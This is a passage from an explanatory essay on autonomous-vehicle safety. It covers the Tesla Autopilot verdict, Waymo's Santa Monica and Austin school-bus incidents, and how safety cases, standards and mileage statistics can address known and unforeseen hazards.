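In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they can far exceed the victims' losses. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom had allowed the plaintiffs to seek them because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life".

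Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. On November 9, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, so the award may still be reduced or thrown out.

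The verdict would also have been worth much less if the victim had been the driver, as most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states, even if the jury agreed that Autopilot had a design defect. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to the school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

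### The child in Santa Monica

When a Level 4 car crashes, there is no human driver to blame, but a pedestrian may still be blamed. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school was driving past a line of stopped cars. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of the 15 mph zone. NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it released these preliminary facts in March.

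Police said the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV", and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo estimated from its model of an attentive human driver that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed would have carried more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

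Waymo did not call the crash an edge case or unavoidable. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had used the word "unavoidable" six days earlier, when one of its cars hit an opening car door. Koopman responded to both companies together because he thought they were making the same argument, that the car had done everything physically possible once the danger appeared. He objected that a careful driver who sees double-parked cars and children outside a school slows down before any child steps out. Waymo's model of a human driver covers only the response to a visible conflict. Koopman considered a child appearing between the cars a normal part of school dropoff. He also thought the word "suddenly" seemed intended to blame the victim, since anyone coming out from behind an SUV would appear suddenly.

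Waymo's figures allow a rough check on how much an earlier slowdown would have helped. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Between first braking and hitting the girl, the square of the Waymo's speed fell by at least

17² − 6² = 253.

A car braking from the same point and just as hard would therefore have stopped in time from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the Waymo would have stopped just short of her. The calculation is approximate, because a slower car would have arrived later and the girl would have been somewhere else. Even so, one or two miles per hour could have mattered.

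Both sides may be right. Waymo's car may well have braked sooner than a person could have, but it may also have been going too fast for a school drop-off, even though it was well below the 25 mph limit. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

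Whether a robotaxi drove carelessly may matter less in court than it would for a human driver. When a person runs a red light, the victim can sue over the driving itself. The victim of a robotaxi may have to prove that the product was defective, which can require experts and access to the company's data. In his 2023 testimony, Koopman proposed giving a computer driver the same duty of care as a human one and making the manufacturer responsible for any breach. Under that rule, a lawyer could simply ask whether a careful driver would have gone past the school at 17 mph. The driving would not be excused because the software had trained on few similar scenes.

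### Hindsight, priorities and candour

Defenders of the companies reasonably reply that every crash looks foreseeable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24% said yes. They told others that the flood had happened and asked whether the city was negligent for not taking the precaution, and 57% said it was. Like the second group, investigators, jurors and critics of robotaxis judge after the event.

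Florida law requires a jury to judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, not when the injury happened. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the Benavides jury ignored this rule. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a geofence, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was industry custom in 2019, and that the extra braking would have caused more false alarms.

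Documents written before a crash are the best check on hindsight. In 2017, after the Williston crash, NTSB recommended that manufacturers confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Cadillac's Super Cruise, which went on sale that year, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. So the danger and two of the remedies were documented before McGee bought his car. The remedies would not necessarily have saved Benavides Leon, though. A geofence would have left McGee driving without the system, and the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that it would not have stopped him from accelerating.

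Engineers also use the label innocently. A team with hundreds of known faults has to decide which to fix first, and "edge case" marks the ones that seldom come up. But if the team ranks faults by frequency alone, it would fix one that causes an awkward stop every 100,000 miles before one that could kill somebody every 50 million miles. Once a fault is on the team's list, it is also hard for the company to claim later that nobody foresaw it. In a lawsuit, an internal note calling a situation an edge case could therefore help the plaintiff more than the company.

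That gives companies a reason to record less. Tesla's logs of McGee's strikeouts became evidence against it, and the plaintiffs would have had less evidence if Tesla had not kept them. The law removes part of this incentive. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, and NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. But no rule requires an engineer to say publicly that the software had never trained on a scene like the one in the crash, and lawyers may advise against it.

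Concealing information about a crash can also hurt the company. Regulators found discrepancies in General Motors' reporting of a Cruise crash, which contributed to the company's decision to close the business. The timeline of the Santa Monica crash reminded Semafor of that episode. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, but the broader public first heard of it from a company blog post five days later. The Chamber also warns that large verdicts act as an "innovation tax" and will keep safety features off the market. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability instead encourages companies to build safer products. Both groups have an interest in the answer, and the verdict is too recent for either prediction to have been tested.

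### How to measure the effect of the label

Koopman's charge that companies use terms like "edge case" to deflect blame is an opinion drawn from examples. He doesn't measure how listeners respond to these terms. The Tempe and Key Largo crashes don't show their effect either, because prosecutors and Tesla's lawyers could point to a distracted driver without calling anything an edge case.

Two related experiments make it plausible that calling a crash an edge case shifts blame, though neither tested that term. In 2019, Tara Goddard and colleagues gave 999 people different versions of a news story about a car hitting a pedestrian. Readers blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more when the wording focused on the driver. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated system less than a human when the two shared control and both made mistakes.

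Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They would give everyone the same account of a crash, including how often such scenes occur, and vary only whether a company spokesperson calls it an "edge case", a "known limitation" or simply a "crash". Participants would then divide 100 points of blame among the company, the driver, the pedestrian and bad luck. If individual answers typically differ by about 25 points, roughly 400 people per version would be enough to detect an average shift of five points. The stated frequency would have to stay the same because people may reasonably blame a company less for a failure that really is rare.

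An experiment like this could show that the label shifts blame, but not that companies choose it for that purpose. Testing their motive would require comparing public statements with internal records of the same crashes. If engineers had recorded a crash as a repeated fault and the press office then called it an edge case, that would be strong evidence that the company was deflecting blame.

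## What each view requires of safety assurance

A developer has to show that a car is safe enough before releasing it. If known design limitations cause most crashes, the developer should list the hazards and show that the car handles each one. If rare configurations cause most crashes, the developer also needs evidence about scenes that nobody has listed. Engineers usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

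### From a known hazard to a release decision

ISO 21448, the standard that defines functional insufficiency, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer identifies the harm that could follow, then the insufficiency and triggering condition that would lead to it. The developer then changes the design or restricts the system's use, tests the result, and compares the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. The standard sets out these steps but lets the developer choose most of the numbers.

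In the example of the fire truck hidden behind a van, the car is travelling at 65 mph and needs about 75 metres to stop. If the developer assumes that the van is 5 metres long and will swerve at least 30 metres before the truck, the car must stay at least 40 metres, or about 1.4 seconds at that speed, behind any vehicle it can't see past. An engineer can program this requirement and a tester can check it. It also makes an assumption about other drivers explicit. If the van swerves only 20 metres before the truck, the car will have 10 metres too little to stop in.

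A team could test the requirement by following a real van towards a soft dummy truck and varying the speed, the light, the truck's angle and when the van swerves. Simulation would cover combinations too numerous or too dangerous for a track.

The release criterion depends on how often the scene occurs. Suppose the developer will accept one such collision per 100 million miles, and its cars meet the scene once per 200,000 miles. The car may then fail in at most one of every 500 encounters. A car that failed exactly that often would complete 1,500 encounters without failing only about 5% of the time, so 1,500 clean runs are good evidence that the car meets the criterion. But the runs have to be as varied and difficult as real encounters, because repeating the easiest version 1,500 times would show very little.

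### The US automatic braking standard

Regulators sometimes specify the tests themselves. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Its text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to avoid touching a stopped vehicle at any test speed from 6 to 50 mph without help from the driver. In tests at 43 to 62 mph, the driver also brakes, one second after the collision warning. For pedestrians, the system must operate between 6 and 45 mph. The pedestrian requirements cover daylight and darkness, and in one test a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction.

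These speeds are far above the 12 and 25 mph of the older IIHS test, and they include the speed at which the Tesla hit the fire truck in Culver City. But the layout is much simpler than in that crash. The stopped vehicle is directly in the test car's path and faces the same way. The track is dry and straight, with no fog, rain or low sun in line with the car. The route may not pass under a bridge, gantry or overhead sign, which removes some of the radar echoes from stationary objects that led designers to filter radar.

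The car also gets a clear, straight approach starting five seconds from impact. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA measured visibility, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard for less than five seconds. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) acknowledges that real roads vary in ways that such a standard cannot test efficiently.

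Carmakers still find the tests hard. They asked NHTSA to allow repeated attempts at each one, requiring, for example, five passes out of seven, but it refused. If a car had a 2% chance of touching the target on any run, it would have about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 30 runs. Yet 30 clean runs would show only that the chance of contact on any run is probably below 10%. Meeting the standard can therefore be hard for a manufacturer and still be weak evidence of safety on the road.

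Most manufacturers have until September 1, 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirements. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031, because braking systems on 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA completes the change (Jacob, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). Safety advocates called the proposal an unnecessary delay (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

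The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the next month. The association's head, John Bozzella, said in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* that without substantial changes the standard would make cars unpredictable and erratic to drive. His complaint fits the trade-off with false braking. The standard includes two tests for false braking, one of them with a steel plate on the road, but real roads have many more things that a car could mistake for an obstacle.

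A familiar hazard can be hard to fix. Carmakers, for example, still struggle with a scene as common as a stopped vehicle.

### Operating limits and checks on repairs

A developer that can't yet make a car handle a hazard can keep the car away from it. In older vehicles, the driver decides when the weather is too bad to go on. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits, which includes responding safely when a downpour arrives despite a sunny forecast.

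Some limits depend on what the car can measure. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car with 60 metres of visibility must travel at no more than about 57 mph to stop within that distance. If its software wrongly estimates visibility at 80 metres, it will permit 67 mph. A test of the limit must therefore include fog or dust in which the software has to estimate visibility itself.

Limits on time and place are easier to enforce. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The Austin district said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo would have lost some business on school days, but the restriction would have kept its cars away from most stopped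 school buses while engineers looked for the cause.

Repairs need testing too, since several of Waymo's did not end the failures they were meant to fix. For a common scene, the fleet's ordinary driving can quickly show whether a repair worked. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose the number is 3,000, and the repair is meant to cut illegal passes to below one in 10,000 encounters. About 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show this with 95% confidence, and the fleet would have that many in ten weeks while schools are in session.

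The developer would have to count every encounter with a school bus, and somebody else should count the passes. Austin's school district could count the passes because its buses carry cameras. With both counts, NHTSA could much more easily settle its recall query about the school bus repair.

This evidence covers little beyond the listed hazards. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can find enough of the hazards before release, which may be impossible if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail. A car could pass every stopped-vehicle test at every speed and still misjudge a pickup being towed at an angle.

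### How many miles without a death

Counting crashes over real miles does not require a list of hazards, because crashes caused by unlisted hazards are counted too. But deaths are so rare that a record without any proves little until it covers a very large number of miles.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

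e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After n miles without an event, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. US roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that wants to show it is no worse needs

n = 3 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a death. The RAND figure of 275 million miles comes from the same calculation with a slightly lower death rate.

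One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 525 million. To show that the fleet is twice as safe as human drivers, a developer would need 500 million miles without a death. The hypothetical fleet from the earlier examples, at two million miles a week, would take nearly two and a half years to drive 250 million miles.

During that time the developer would change the software repeatedly. If it released a new version every six weeks and counted only the miles on that version, it would have 12 million miles at most. With no deaths over that distance, it could show only that its death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, a limit about 20 times the human rate. Developers can reasonably give earlier miles some weight because most of the software stays the same, but not full weight, because new releases introduced both Waymo's school bus fault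 and the fault behind Cruise's collision with an articulated bus.

The calculation also assumes that future driving resembles past driving. A clean record in Phoenix is weak evidence that a vehicle will drive safely in Boston snow. And the overall rate can be low even if one type of scene is very dangerous, provided the fleet seldom encounters it.

Simulation can produce rare failures faster. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method for testing systems such as drones and adaptive cruise control. A statistical model first estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Testers then draw many of their runs from the unsafe side and correct for the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling.

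For example, suppose a car fails in one particular condition that comes up once in a million encounters. Testers make it come up in one run out of ten, which is 100,000 times too often, so each failure counts as only 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 runs they see about 100 failures, and the corrected estimate is

100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = one in a million.

Ordinary sampling would probably have needed millions of runs to find even a few. Testers also take some runs from normal conditions in case the model has learned the wrong boundary.

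In DNV's simulated trials, the method gave tighter limits on the failure rate than ordinary sampling. Those limits hold only if the simulator is realistic and the testers know how often each condition occurs. The estimate leaves out any scene the simulator can't produce. The method is therefore best suited to a common type of scene in which the car fails under conditions nobody has yet identified.

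### Estimating what is missing from the list

A developer's log of surprises offers some evidence about kinds of surprise the developer has not yet seen. If the log holds 200 surprises, and 60 of them are of kinds that occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 60/200, or 30%.

This is because 60 of the 200 records in the log are one-offs, with no other record of the same kind. A record taken out at random would therefore have a 30% chance of looking new compared with the remaining 199, and the next surprise has about the same chance of being new.

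The estimate does not give the number of kinds of surprise still unseen or the harm they would do. If surprises occurred once per 500,000 miles, new kinds would turn up about once per 1.7 million miles. If one in 100 of those caused a serious injury, the fleet would have one such injury per 167 million miles. The share that cause injury is the weakest part of this calculation, because the developer has to infer it from surprises it has already seen.

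The answer also depends on how the developer sorts its records, just as the rarity of a crash depends on how it is described. These invented numbers all refer to the same 200 surprises.

| How the developer sorts the surprises | One-offs | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By broad scene, such as "road works" | 4 | 2% |
| By the fault that caused them | 60 | 30% |
| By the full scene, including angles, light and traffic | 180 | 90% |

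Depending on how surprises are sorted, a company eager to launch could quote 2% and a critic could quote 90%. Sorting by fault is the most useful for a release decision. Two surprises count as the same kind if the same repair would have prevented both, so the 30% is the chance that the next surprise will need a repair the developer has not made. Preferably, someone outside the launch team should do the sorting.

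Even a careful count covers only past events. Moving into a new city changes which unexpected situations the cars encounter, and a software update can create new ones.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

If some surprises will always remain, the car needs a safe response to scenes it can't interpret. Its software first has to detect such scenes. Low confidence scores are one sign, but the scores can be high even when the software is wrong. Developers can also train several networks separately and look for disagreement between them, or check whether the camera and lidar give conflicting results.

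Automated driving software can also treat its own wrong forecasts as a warning. The Waymo cars in Phoenix probably kept predicting that the towed pickup would leave the lane. If so, the software could have compared those forecasts with what the pickup did and slowed the cars.

Some situations would get past all these checks. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene. Software may correctly identify the tape as a flimsy strip of plastic that poses no collision threat, and drive through it. The sensor readings match and the confidence is high, but the software has no information that the tape means "keep out".

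To test a detector, a developer can hold back whole kinds of scene from training and see how many of them the detector flags as unfamiliar. If it flags 34 out of 40 kinds, the estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 94%. This test provides some of the most direct evidence available about hazards nobody has thought of, but the estimate applies to them only if the held-back kinds are about as hard to detect. The held-back kinds may well be easier, since somebody did think of them.

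A sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. If each car called for help once per 100 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would make 20,000 calls. At two minutes each, those calls would occupy about 17 full-time staff. One call per 10 miles would require ten times as many staff, so staffing costs put pressure on developers to make the detector less sensitive.

Once the software detects an odd scene, the car can slow down, pull over or stop where it is. Engineers can test these few manoeuvres as they would any other known hazard. This is much simpler than testing every strange scene, because the number of such scenes has no obvious limit.

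Stopping can still cause harm. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while it was pulling over, and robotaxis that stop when they are unsure have blocked fire crews in San Francisco. Many cars can also stop at once. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that became stranded after a concert reportedly overloaded the phone network. They suggest fixed rules for these cases, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire truck with its lights on is nearby and avoiding a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

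### Remote assistance and the Austin school bus

When a robotaxi stops because it is unsure, a remote assistant often decides what happens next. Koopman thinks robotaxis cannot yet operate safely without such help outside very restricted conditions. He names four things that have to go right:

1. The car detects that it needs help.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including what happened before the call.
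3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
4. The company keeps dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car may have no way to correct them.

Suppose the car recognises 90% of the scenes in which it needs help, and the assistant understands 95% of those, has the time and control to act in 90%, and then gives the right answer in 98%. Together they handle

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 75%

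of the scenes correctly. Each step looks respectable, but a quarter of the scenes end without the right help. Most of those would probably do no harm, as most human mistakes on the road do none.

An emergency that affects many cars makes the time problem worse. If a power cut stops 400 robotaxis and 20 assistants each need one minute per car, the last car waits 20 minutes. Koopman argues that companies should plan their staffing for power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens.

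A remote assistant's mistake caused one of the incidents that NTSB is investigating in Austin. At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which describes NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that six vehicles in all passed the bus. Koopman's slides show that three human drivers passed it before the Waymo did.

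Much of the process worked. The software had detected its own uncertainty, the car was standing still, and the assistant was able to reply. It is unclear whether the assistant had a poor view of the bus or misread a good one. A wrong "no" could have led to a child's death, whereas a wrong "yes" would have meant a short wait for the passengers. Waymo could therefore require a second assistant to confirm that a bus is inactive, or keep the car stopped for as long as its cameras detect a stop arm.

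The scene was also known and common. Remote assistance is most useful for scenes that nobody anticipated. Relying on it for school buses adds a source of human error to a task the car should handle itself. Suppose cars meet 3,000 school buses a week and ask for help with 1% of them, and assistants give dangerously wrong answers to 1% of those requests. That is about one dangerous answer every three weeks, or one per 10,000 buses, which alone uses up the whole allowance in the earlier repair example.

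Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote assistants, and they refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. He found that staff qualifications and permitted communication delays varied widely, and asked NHTSA to investigate. Unless a safety case includes how often remote assistants intervene, readers can't distinguish what the software does well from what the assistants do for it.

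### When a good average hides a repeated failure

Peña told CBS News that Waymo was confident its cars performed better than people around school buses, and noted that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars committed at least two dozen violations in roughly half a school year, a pace of about 48 a year, or about 0.5% of the human total. The cars did better than people only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of encounters with stopped school buses in Austin, and checking that requires a count of encounters.

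Koopman and Widen would not accept the defence even if the comparison favoured Waymo. Many companies judge safety by "positive risk balance", meaning fewer crashes on average than human drivers. Koopman and Widen argue that an average can hide a pattern of harm that people would reject if they saw it. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

If 100 people now die on the roads, about 18 are pedestrians. In the imagined case, 50 people would die and 36 would be pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would double, shifting risk from people in cars to people on foot. In another example, total deaths fall while more emergency workers die at the roadside.

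They therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. Other constraints might limit the harm to a particular group or forbid a pattern of illegal driving. Under this definition, a car that keeps passing stopped school buses is unacceptable even if it rarely hits anything elsewhere. In their view, a car that deliberately rolled through stop signs would also pose an unreasonable risk, even if a study showed that doing so reduced rear-end collisions.

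Constraints on automated driving can lead to more deaths. If the only choice were between the imagined technology and today's roads, refusing the technology would mean failing to prevent 50 of every 100 deaths. Koopman and Widen's argument is weakest in that situation, but developers seldom face that choice. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day and preserved most of whatever safety benefit they offer. A good average safety record is a reason to keep a fleet running while the developer repairs a fault, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault unrepaired.

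US recall practice already works partly this way. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA looks for a defect associated with a pattern of losses, and has not historically excused such a defect on the grounds that the vehicle is safe overall.

### How standards and laws treat the two kinds of hazard

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for automated vehicles that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case. It provides long lists of prompts to help developers notice known hazards they have left out. For unlisted hazards, it requires "safety performance indicators", which measure whether a claim in the safety case remains true in service. For example, a developer might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the fleet's actual rate is higher, the claim has failed and the developer has to respond, even if nobody has been hurt.

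Koopman and Widen consider UL 4600 better suited to surprises than ISO 21448, which also allows for improvement after release but assumes that the car will have no unreasonable risk on the first day. They acknowledge that UL 4600 lets the developer define "safe". A developer could set a weak goal and then prove that the car met it.

US federal rules deal mainly with known hazards. The vehicle standards list specific tests, and recalls usually follow a pattern of failures. Neither requires a developer to present a safety case in advance. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles And Withdraws AV STEP*. On the same day it proposed adapting its brake standard to cars without pedals. An October proposal would set rules for optional cyan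 lamps that identify automated cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Both proposals concern equipment and would not test how a car responds to an unfamiliar scene.

The UN's Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, addresses situations closer to the crashes in this dispute. It forbids the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In one of its track tests, the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stationary one, much as happened in Culver City. The regulation also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis, which can cover hazards that the track tests leave out. The UN forum that produced it has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case and reports on how the systems perform in service.

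Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard and leaves the detailed tests to later rules. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than requiring them to beat the average driver. The act also lets regulators intervene once a car is on the road, when hazards that nobody listed in advance are most likely to appear.

### Matching the evidence to the hazard

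The right evidence for a developer to use depends on whether the type of scene is common and whether anyone knows how the failure happens. If the scene is common, the car encounters it often enough for the developer to measure a failure rate directly. If the mechanism is known, engineers can stage the failure even when the scene is rare. If the scene is rare and the mechanism unknown, the developer has to rely on how well the car handles surprises in general.

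| Scene type | Failure mechanism | Example | Evidence before release | Evidence in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Known | A car moves off to get out of a stopped school bus's way | Enough varied clean runs to meet a stated failure rate | Illegal passes per encounter, with an outside count |
| Common | Unknown | Cars keep entering closed freeway lanes after a repair | Targeted simulation to find where the car fails, with the car kept off such roads until engineers find the cause | Entries per closure, with an investigation of each one |
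| Rare | Known | Software expects a towed pickup to travel in the direction it points | Staged tests of the same mistake in other settings, such as skidding or reversing vehicles | A search of fleet records for other failures of the same kind |
| Rare | Unknown | A surprise that nobody has listed | Detection tests on kinds of scene held back from training, plus tests of safe stops and remote assistance | Serious crashes per mile, and the share of surprises that are of new kinds |
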